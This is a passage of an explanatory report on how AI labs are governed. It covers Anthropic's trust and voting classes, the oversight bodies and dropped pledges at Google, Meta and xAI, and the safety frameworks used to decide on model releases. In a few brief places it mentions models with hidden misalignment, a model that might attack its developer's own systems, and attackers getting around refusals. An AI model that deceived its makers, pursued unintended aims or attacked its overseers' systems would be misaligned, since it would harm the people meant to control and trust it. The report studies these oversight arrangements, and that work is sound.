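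The trust's four seats are a majority of the seven-seat board, but only three were filled as of October 7. Those three directors were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, held the fourth seat until he resigned in May.

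That left the board split three to three, and the chief executive had the casting vote in a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. So for more than four months in 2026, a year of hard decisions about dangerous models, the trust lacked the majority it was entitled to, though nobody had taken it away. The trustees may have had a good reason to wait, such as a search for the right person or the coming change in structure, but they have not given one publicly.

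### Five classes of stock

The listing gave Anthropic a new voting system, which International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit set out by class of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary holders | One per share |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters, from a single share |
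| T | The LTBT | Elects and removes the Class T directors, and generally has no other vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires |

"General matters" include shareholder proposals and the election of every director who isn't a Class T director. Even if all the Class A holders voted against the founders, the founders would win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains, and a majority decides. Four people can therefore settle any general vote at a company worth more than $1 trillion. Their control doesn't depend on how much stock they own, and new shares don't dilute it.

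The founders' 50.1 per cent is enough to elect three of the seven directors. Press accounts differ on the other four seats.

NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* reports that the trust appoints four directors and the founders effectively control the appointment of three. According to an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News, the trust elects only three directors by itself. It nominates a seventh director, but the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

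| Account | Trust fills alone | Other stockholders fill | Needs the trust and the committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the listing (loops) | 4, one of them vacant | 3 | 0 |
| After the listing (NPR) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| After the listing (Boston 25 News) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The two accounts probably describe the same arrangement. In the passages of the prospectus that the press quotes, Anthropic states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" the Class T directors, and that these directors will make up a majority of the board. A majority of seven is at least four, so the disputed seat must be a Class T seat. The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and a requirement for the committee's consent would be one. On this reading, NPR counted all the seats that belong to the trust, and the Associated Press counted only those it can fill without the committee's consent. This is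 an inference, since neither story quotes the clause itself.

The trust's power depends on which account is right. If it can choose four directors by itself, they could pass a motion by four votes to three. If it needs the committee's agreement on the fourth and can't get it, the seat stays empty and the board splits three to three. A tie normally defeats a motion, so the trust's directors could block anything that needs the board's approval, such as a merger, but they could not order the company to do anything, such as delay a release that management has already decided on. The trustees in that case also could not act alone to remove a director in the seventh seat who came to side with the founders.

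Reuters reports that Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts a "controlled company", and Anthropic qualifies because the trust can elect most of its board. Anthropic is using this exemption to put a founder on a committee that may limit the trust's power to elect directors.

### The case for this design

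Anthropic's arrangement insulates the company from investors. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors had to sell to Elon Musk in 2022, whatever they thought of him, because he offered so much more than the company was worth. Anthropic's board can weigh the public interest against such an offer. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that the founders' votes could also make an unwanted merger or takeover bid more difficult. The business partners who hold Class N stock generally can't vote.

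Anthropic also argues that its founders in particular can be trusted. The draft prospectus reported in Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* describes them as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI together in 2020, and all seven are still at Anthropic. They have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Seven people also share control, whereas SpaceX's recent listing concentrated it in Musk.

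Their conduct offers some support. Early in 2026 Anthropic resisted letting the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and the US government responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk. Managers who cared only about revenue would probably have agreed to the Pentagon's terms. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems are safe, and would not bend to business or political pressure.

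The founders' record is better evidence than their pledges. Each founder's stake is now worth more than $20 billion, so someone who gives away 80 per cent still keeps at least $4 billion. Even the donated part can be a temptation, because a founder who wants to do a lot of good with the money has a reason to want a high share price. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell with no apparent connection to the former director, worries about a Silicon Valley "echo chamber" in which people sincerely believe that their work benefits humanity and may not ask the right questions. A director the founders would not have picked helps guard against this kind of error, and the need for the nominating committee's consent would make it harder to appoint one.

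### Overriding or dissolving the trust

Anthropic has always left a way around the trust. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the trust's outside lawyers, explains that the original rules let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. The required supermajority rose over time. The provision was meant to provide a way out if an untested institution went badly wrong.

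Critics thought stockholders might be able to override the trust too easily. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an early post from the website AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust while Anthropic kept the details private. If a few big investors held enough stock to reach the threshold, the trust could do only what they tolerated. Anthropic could have answered this concern by publishing the percentages.

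The override was still hard to inspect in October 2026. Loops found no provision in the certificate of incorporation that let other stockholders override the trust. The certificate allowed Class T stock to be converted into common stock, but only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. Loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

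For the listed company, NPR reports a different rule. Dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven co-founders and a majority vote of the shareholders who have voting rights. This protects the trust from outside investors, who can no longer dissolve it by themselves, however many shares they buy. The danger now is that the founders, whose decisions the trust is there to check, will agree to dissolve it and win the shareholder vote.

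### Could founders and employees ally against the trustees?

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks the founders and employees could override the trustees. He gave NPR the example of a dispute between the trustees and the founders over whether an advanced model is safe enough or should be held back for a couple of months for more tests. In that case, he said, the founders and employees might "basically ally against the trustee and neutralize their control rights". Mowshowitz also reads the prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust with the employees' help.

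It isn't clear why the founders would need the employees. If this shareholder vote works like a vote on general matters, seven founders who agree already have their 50.1 per cent. But Tallarita and Mowshowitz both include the employees, so the votes are probably counted differently here, and the trust may be one of the limited matters on which holders of Class E stock can vote.

Employees would have a financial motive to oppose a long delay, which would probably lower the share price. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at an estimated $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each. They could sell up to a tenth of their shares on the first day of trading, but the value of the rest would depend on the later price. OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive in 2023, when they had much less money at stake.

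Several things make Tallarita's scenario less likely. The founders must be unanimous, so a single co-founder with doubts about the model could save the trust. Anthropic's employees may not vote for their own financial interest, since many of them joined because of safety. A vote also takes time to organise, and in a dispute over a two-month delay, the delay might end before the votes were counted. Customers, regulators and Anthropic's own researchers would also notice if the company abolished its safety trust during a dispute about safety.

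The alliance is possible, but the founders would rarely need it, because they run the company and a release goes ahead unless the board stops it. If the Associated Press is right about the seventh seat, the nominating committee can deny the trust a dependable majority by withholding consent, which requires neither unanimity nor a shareholder vote. Gadinis similarly argues that trustees who disagree with the directors would have to go to the trouble of removing them, and "may not be able to remove a majority." Dissolution matters more as a threat in a long conflict, because trustees who know that the founders can abolish the trust may be more selective about when to oppose them.

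### After the founders

Founder control would end about a year and a half after five of the seven founders left Founder LLC. If fewer than three remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear without compensation. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic from then on, since it would elect most of the board and no other holder would have a guaranteed majority.

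The board would also split into three groups of directors serving staggered three-year terms. This is an old defence against takeovers, because a hostile buyer can replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. Most large American companies have abandoned staggered terms because they make directors less responsive to shareholders, but Anthropic would adopt them for that reason.

Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that the trust's share goes to someone with no commitment to the mission. The company's rules would still require directors to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose, but an independent body would no longer choose them.

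According to NPR, dissolving the trust requires the approval of all seven co-founders, but it is unclear whose approval counts after one of them leaves. If only those still in Founder LLC have a say, each departure makes the trust easier to dissolve, and the approval of three people could eventually be enough.

### What the trust and the board have visibly done

The public record of the trust's actions consists almost entirely of appointments. Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Jay Kreps to the board, and later Narasimhan. Liddell joined in February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Anthropic's announcement did not mention the trust, but loops inferred by elimination that the trust must have chosen him. The trust has also replaced some of its own members and left one board seat empty for months.

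These are respectable choices. Narasimhan, for example, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines in an industry where a regulator can keep a product off the market. But there is no public case of the trust removing a director, or of trustees objecting to a release, a training run or a change in Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic also hasn't disclosed what the trustees learn about a model before its release, or when they learn it.

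Gadinis does credit the trust with a part in one decision. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and he told NPR that the agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay its release. He added that Anthropic felt it was ahead of its competitors at the time, which made it easier to wait. He may be right about the trust, but he was commenting from outside, and Anthropic has not published any account of the trustees' involvement. It is also unclear whether the trustees strengthened the company's resolve in its dispute with the Pentagon or had no part in it.

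At the time of the filing, the members of the board's safety and risk committee were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust appears to have elected both, and neither is a founder or an employee, so on paper the committee is more independent of management than the nominating committee. None of its decisions are public. The chair of OpenAI's equivalent committee has testified under oath that his committee formally asked for two delays, but nobody has given comparable evidence about Anthropic's committee.

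## Google, Meta and xAI: pledges under ordinary corporate control

Google, Meta and xAI have no trust or nonprofit parent that elects directors to protect a mission. Shareholders elect the directors, as at most companies, but the founders of all three have enough votes that nobody can outvote them. The companies' pledges last as long as the founders and managers want them to, unless a law or regulator requires otherwise.

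Google's parent company, Alphabet, has two kinds of voting share, Class A with one vote each and Class B with ten. According to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026), co-founder Larry Page held 27.4 per cent of the votes in April 2026 and co-founder Sergey Brin held 25.3 per cent. Neither has had an executive title since 2019, but both are directors, and if they vote together they can elect or remove the whole board. Their combined 52.7 per cent is close to the 50.1 per cent that Anthropic's founders hold, but Anthropic's founders can't use their votes to fill the board seats that belong to the trust.

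### The ethics board that DeepMind asked for

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in 2014 for a reported £400 million. As part of the deal, it agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to ensure that its AI technology wasn't abused. Three years later the Guardian was still asking where the board was, in *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?*

DeepMind's founders also wanted legal independence. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021) quotes a May 2021 Wall Street Journal report that the founders had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, because they believed no single company should control the powerful AI they were researching. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, one of the founders, told staff on a video call that the negotiations were over.

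Hassabis said an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses, so most of the reviewers would be assessing their own company's projects. Fudzilla (2021) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, was on the board and that Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, was about to join. It isn't clear whether this was the board promised in 2014.

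The timing helps explain why DeepMind failed to get Google to give up control. Its founders could have refused to sell in 2014, but by 2021 Google owned the company and had little reason to agree. Nobody else could make Google agree either. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had leverage over OpenAI because it began as a charity, which DeepMind never was.

### An outside council that lasted nine days

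On March 26, 2019, Google's chief legal officer, Kent Walker, announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. The council would review the company's projects and plans, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an AI council to head off controversy* (2019). Its eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. They were to meet four times that year to discuss hard cases such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions.

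The council could only make recommendations. After controversy over two of its members, recounted in Reuters' *Google to pull plug on AI ethics council* (2019), Google dissolved it on April 4. In a note added to *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), Google wrote that the council "can't function as we wanted" and that the company would find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

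Google may have been right that this group couldn't work, but it could have replaced two members and kept the other six, and nothing required it to try. An outside body has little power to resist a company that can abolish it in a day, however distinguished its members are. Anthropic's executives at least can't dismiss its trustees.

### The weapons pledge

Google's AI Principles came out of staff protests. In 2018 thousands of employees signed a petition against Project Maven, under which Google was developing AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and dozens resigned. Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract and published the principles days later, on June 7. In *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, Kelleher (2018) described them as a refusal to pursue many kinds of weapons and surveillance.

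The original text of Google's *AI Principles* listed weapons under "AI applications we will not pursue". That was specific enough for an employee who saw Google designing a weapon to know that the company was breaking its word. But the pledge was weak on enforcement. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out at the time that chief executive Sundar Pichai did not specify how Google or Alphabet would be accountable for following the principles.

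On February 4, 2025, Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance. In Google's *Responsible AI*, Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, announced three new tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They said Google would stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights" and would assess whether the benefits of each piece of work "substantially outweigh potential risks".

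Under its 2018 AI principles, Google weighed benefits against risks for technologies with a material risk of harm, but it separately pledged not to build weapons. The revised principles apply the same test to weapons, so Google can accept a contract to build one if it judges that the benefits are large enough.

Google's stated reasons for the revision were that AI had become a general-purpose technology with billions of users and that countries were competing to lead in it. Hassabis and Manyika wrote that democracies should lead and that companies should help support national security. These are serious arguments, and plenty of people who worry about AI would accept them, but Google did not openly present them as reasons for dropping the weapons pledge, which the post never mentions. When AFP asked about the change, a spokesperson referred the agency to the same post, according to AFP's report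 in Fortune (2025). The Office of Senator Markey complained in a letter to Google that the closest the post came to the subject was vague language about pursuing AI responsibly.

It is also unclear who approved the decision. The Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), a Canadian investor group, wrote in its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) that shareholders were left wondering whether Alphabet's board even knew of the change.

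### Google's present review bodies

A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind now has formal authority over frontier models and "approves model releases", according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Products built on the models go through separate reviews. A written safety framework sets the capability levels that Google's reviewers look for.

Google describes the forum without saying who sits on it, whether it has ever refused a release, or who can overrule it. In an ordinary company the forum's superiors could overrule it, which would mean Hassabis, then Pichai, then Alphabet's board, and finally Page and Brin as the controlling shareholders.

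A second body, the AGI Futures Council, brings together senior Google managers and Alphabet directors. It discusses the long-term risks and benefits of AGI, including technical safety, and makes recommendations to the board and management. It cannot stop anything itself, but it lets some directors hear about safety regularly, before a crisis.

All of Alphabet's directors share responsibility for AI risk. Since October 2025, the board has had a Risk and Compliance Committee, which covers legal, policy, reputational and operational risks, including those related to AI "as needed". All its members are independent under Alphabet's standards. The board's committees can hire outside advisers without management's consent, which is useful if directors doubt what the company's staff tell them.

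At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, SHARE proposed that the audit committee's charter explicitly cover AI and its effects on human rights. Alphabet had added wording on civil and human rights to that charter in 2020 and removed it in October 2025. SHARE argued that nobody is clearly answerable for AI when three committees and the full board share oversight of it and none of their charters mentions it. Alphabet replied that broad charters let the committees be "nimble and flexible" across the many kinds of risk AI involves, and that the full board already discusses AI regularly.

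A charter that mentions AI doesn't make directors ask good questions, and a subject this important probably belongs with the whole board. But broad charters make it hard for an outsider to identify a failure of duty, because no committee has a specific task to neglect. The proposal failed, along with the nine other shareholder proposals at the meeting. Page and Brin's votes made that almost certain, since the board had recommended voting against all ten.

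### Meta

One founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls Meta. He is chief executive and chairs the board, and his shares with ten votes each give him a majority of shareholder votes. The directors could in theory dismiss him as chief executive, but he could then replace them.

Meta's board has a clearer formal responsibility for overseeing AI than Alphabet's. The charter of its standing Privacy and Product Compliance Committee covers generative AI, and SHARE cites it as an example that Alphabet should follow. However, the charter only assigns oversight to certain directors, and Zuckerberg's votes decide who those directors are.

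Meta's best-known outside check is the Oversight Board, a panel that Meta created and funded through a trust. The board issued its first decisions in January 2021. It hears disputes over posts on Meta's social networks, and Meta has promised to follow its rulings on whether a post stays up. The board's wider policy recommendations are advisory. It can rule on an AI-generated image that someone posts on Instagram, but it has no authority over whether Meta trains or releases the model that made the image.

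This limit is a pity, because the Oversight Board, unlike the AI safety bodies, publishes its decisions with reasons, including those that go against Meta. If Google's launch forum or OpenAI's safety committee published even a summary of the cases it had considered, outsiders would know far more about how strict it is. Model releases are harder to discuss in public than deleted posts, since a full account of a dangerous capability might help someone misuse it, but a count of refusals and delays would not carry that risk.

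Decisions about Meta's models therefore rest with its managers and ultimately with Zuckerberg. This arrangement can also lead to caution. In September 2026 he said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He holds a majority of the votes, so he could delay the model without fearing that investors would remove him.

### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, a legal form similar to the Delaware public benefit corporation. xAI dropped that status by May 2024, after Musk had sued OpenAI for abandoning its founding mission. The change attracted little attention until CNBC reported it in August 2025.

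Dropping its public purpose may have made little practical difference at xAI, because Musk controlled the company before and after. But xAI needed no outside body's approval to drop it, whereas OpenAI Group would need the OpenAI Foundation's approval to change its mission.

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite internet company, absorbed xAI in February 2026 and has since listed its shares, with Musk holding voting control. SpaceX is now responsible for decisions about xAI's Grok models, which its directors must supervise alongside its other businesses. xAI does not appear to have announced any board committee or council that could stop a release against Musk's wishes.

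### The case for ordinary control

The main advantage of ordinary corporate control is clear responsibility. If Meta releases a dangerous model, everyone knows that Mark Zuckerberg could have stopped it. At OpenAI, blame for a bad release might fall on the safety committee, the chief executive, the company's board or the Foundation's board, and each could blame another. But clear responsibility does more good when the person responsible has something to lose, and other shareholders can't vote out a founder who holds a majority of the votes.

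Money is another advantage. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital investment in 2025, which its search and advertising business can fund. It can afford a large safety staff and survive a delayed model, whereas a delay would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI more because they depend on selling AI. This is a reason to expect that Google can be cautious, but it may choose not to be, especially if its managers fear that a rival's chatbot will replace its search engine.

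Large listed companies are also subject to regulators and courts, and legal pressure can change how a board works even when two founders control the votes, as they do at Alphabet. In 2025 shareholders brought a derivative lawsuit, suing Alphabet's directors on the company's behalf for allegedly allowing systematic anticompetitive behaviour. According to SHARE, Alphabet settled by committing to spend $500 million over ten years and to revise its compliance structure, and the settlement led to the creation of the Risk and Compliance Committee.

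The same record shows how slowly this pressure works. SHARE lists a €2.95 billion European fine over advertising technology, a $1.375 billion privacy settlement with Texas and a French fine connected with the training of Google's chatbot. All came after the conduct, in areas where the law was already fairly settled. If a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a fine years later would be no substitute for a person with the power to stop the release. Labs with less ordinary corporate structures are also exposed to regulators. Anthropic is now listed too, and OpenAI answers to two attorneys general as well as the usual regulators.

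### Does the structure show in what the companies do?

The companies differ most clearly on military work. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025, whereas Anthropic resisted the Pentagon's terms in 2026 and suffered for it. But OpenAI has a Pentagon contract even though a nonprofit controls it, so a special structure does not reliably lead a lab to act as Anthropic did. Anthropic's refusal may owe more to its founders than to its trust, whose part in the dispute is unknown.

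Both groups have also delayed or restricted releases. OpenAI's committee formally asked for two delays, Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, and Meta held back a Muse model. The reasons could still differ, because a safety committee might insist on a delay that the chief executive opposes, while Meta has no independent body to impose one on Zuckerberg. Kolter's testimony doesn't make clear whether OpenAI's committee has ever insisted on a delay over the chief executive's opposition.

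Special corporate structures have made a more visible difference to how easily a company can rewrite its own rules. Google removed its weapons pledge in a blog post that didn't mention the pledge, and xAI gave up its public-benefit status more than a year before most people heard about it. OpenAI, by contrast, had to accept two states' conditions before it could restructure. This protects OpenAI's legal form and mission much better than its individual promises, because its directors and managers can still publish new principles whenever they like.

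## Safety frameworks: who decides whether a model may be trained or released

A safety framework turns a general promise of caution into a procedure. The company names a way its models could do enormous harm, sets the level of ability at which that harm becomes realistic, tests new models against that level and judges whether its safeguards are strong enough. Someone then decides whether the company may train or release the model.

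OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all use some version of this procedure, and they borrow from one another. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) notes in its footnotes that two of the company's internal reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced how OpenAI chooses which risks to track. The labs differ in who makes the final decision and in what would make them stop. Each lab writes its own framework and can revise it. Anthropic published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

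### Naming a threat and setting a threshold

OpenAI's framework covers only "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A danger must meet five criteria before OpenAI tracks it fully. There must be a plausible path from AI to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the AI ability involved. The harm must also be severe, impossible to cause in the same way with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or irreversible.

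Three kinds of ability met OpenAI's criteria in 2025: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which had been on the earlier list, because it did not meet the criteria.

Each category has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important software flaws. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can invent and carry out new kinds of attack given only a general goal. OpenAI may not release a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model requires such safeguards even during development.

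### One model through OpenAI's procedure

Suppose OpenAI has trained a coding model that is unusually good at finding security holes. Staff first run automated tests with warning scores that OpenAI set in advance. They test a version that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker might get around the refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get better results from it. Running these tests is also hazardous, as the Hugging Face incident showed.

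The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed a threshold, or it can ask for a "deep dive", which might include tests by human experts or outside evaluators. The group considers all the evidence, so a high score alone doesn't determine its conclusion.

If the group finds that the model is High, staff write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the remaining risk. For this model, the safeguards might include training it to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring users for signs of hacking, and giving the strongest features only to customers whose identity OpenAI has checked. The model could also attack OpenAI's own systems, so the framework requires protection against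 it before OpenAI uses it on a large scale internally.

The group can now recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. This is the vaguest part of the procedure, because OpenAI does not specify how small a risk has to be before safeguards "sufficiently minimize" it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review that is fairly positive about the document's structure, says the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment." An appendix lists the kinds of evidence OpenAI might use, such as how easily expert testers can get around the model's refusals, but OpenAI describes these as illustrations.

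OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises the chief executive. He, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and may accept a risk that the group wanted to reduce. He can also decide without hearing from the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". He appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who settles any disagreement among them. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can overrule the chief executive.

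Overruling the group would be hard to keep secret inside OpenAI. Any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, though OpenAI may limit access to very sensitive information. Employees can also report a suspected breach of the framework.

### If the model is Critical

The framework's guideline for a model that crosses the Critical threshold is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the document's closest thing to a pause pledge, but OpenAI writes the standard for resuming development, and nobody outside the company has to approve it.

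In April 2025, OpenAI said it would update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. The coalition Not For Private Gain points out that the company then designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity while the framework still contained no safeguards for such a model, and objects that OpenAI was improvising protections just when it needed them. OpenAI had anticipated the problem by August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra might be Critical and described urgent work to strengthen the company's safeguards across all stages of training. According to the coalition, OpenAI also said it would update the framework to match.

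### The dispute over the preparedness team

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The *OpenAI Report Card* later treated the report as fact, but OpenAI denies it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told the technology site The Next Web, which had published a story based on the newspaper's report without asking OpenAI for comment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, added the denial the day after the story appeared.

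The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree less than the headlines suggest. The newspaper reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over subjects such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI says it has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, who all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The two mainly disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a team. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report.

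This matters for a model that is dangerous in more than one way. If a system is good at both hacking and AI research, two specialists might each assess only part of the risk, and someone, perhaps Jain or the Safety Advisory Group, would have to combine their findings. Either way, OpenAI was free to reorganise the work, because the framework gives no role to a preparedness team by name.

### How Anthropic decides

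Anthropic builds its procedure around a Risk Report, which it must publish every three to six months under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). This version took effect on July 8 and appears to be the latest. The report covers every publicly available model, and any model used only by Anthropic's staff that poses significantly greater risks than earlier models through automated research or through misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend).

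Anthropic's experts draft the report and their colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the two. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally get the report and the decision only after the executives' approval, though the trust also receives regular briefings.

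An important exception covers the argument that AI in general poses a high risk to the world, but that Anthropic's own models add little because rivals' models are dangerous anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report. This is the closest the trustees come to a veto over a model, but it depends on executives admitting how much they rely on the argument, and the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust.

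Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with every release, so a new model can go on sale between reports. The Responsible Scaling Officer still has to approve relevant release decisions, and if the model is significantly more capable than those Anthropic has already analysed, the company must publish an analysis of its risks. Outsiders can learn more from a long report than from an announcement that a model passed, including where the company's claims are modest. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic says it is very unlikely that its models have severe, hidden misalignment that affects everything they do. But if one did, Anthropic thinks catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

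### How Google DeepMind decides

Google DeepMind first published its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in May 2024. The framework reached version 3.1 on April 17 and was still at that version in late July. Staff check throughout a model's life whether it has reached a dangerous capability level and, if it has, prepare a plan to reduce the risks. They involve outsiders "where required or appropriate", according to Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety*. The Launch Review forum approves releases of frontier models.

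Google DeepMind has expanded its framework in places where its competitors have narrowed theirs. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation and expanded its oversight of models used inside the company, according to iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection*. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its framework a few months earlier. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework then raised the security standard for misuse risks to include measures against insiders. In May 2025 Anthropic had excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its security standards, arguing that the capabilities in question didn't warrant protection against them.

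*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, from the newsletter frontierrisk, considers the update an improvement overall but calls its new governance section "thin". It also criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders.

| | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
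|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Staff, then the Safety Advisory Group | Staff, with internal critics and sometimes outside reviewers | Staff, with outsiders where Google thinks it appropriate |
| Who decides | Chief executive or his delegate; the SSC can overrule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and trust in one case | Launch Review forum, for releases |
| Internal use | Covers major new agents, High cyber models in large-scale use and all Critical models | Covers models with significantly greater misalignment or research risks | Covers some internal deployments, more since version 3.0 |
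| What halts development | A Critical finding, until OpenAI specifies safeguards | A lack of strong safety arguments, but only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all close rivals are careful | Google's summary promises plans to reduce risk and does not mention a halt |
| Who may amend | Chief executive, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | Board, after consulting the trust | Google DeepMind |
| Notice of changes | No notice period | Publication by the day the change takes effect, with a change log | Dated list of versions on its website |

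### What Anthropic removed in February 2026

Before 2026 Anthropic had the plainest promise of the three. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards would keep the risks below acceptable levels. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, explains in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

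Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, removed that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own, include requiring a strong argument that a model will not contribute to a catastrophe.

A promise to delay survives in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research:

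- Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

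If Anthropic had two rivals close behind, one careful and one careless, its promise to delay would not apply, because it would have no clear lead and not every competitor would be careful. In 2026 this was a much more realistic description of the industry than either of the situations in which the promise applies.

Like any company, Anthropic can still choose to pause. It clarified this in version 3.1 after questions from readers, and says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

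In place of the old promise, Anthropic introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of goals that it describes as "not hard commitments". These goals can still be demanding. In February Anthropic set out to build an internal system that could find ways around its biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that, by the company's own assessment, it finished in October, almost three months early. A roadmap helps get safety work done, but it doesn't oblige the company to wait for that work before training the next model.

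### Would a lone pause make the world safer?

Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it paused while others went ahead with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change by someone at Anthropic, adds that the old promise was never as binding as it looked, because Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

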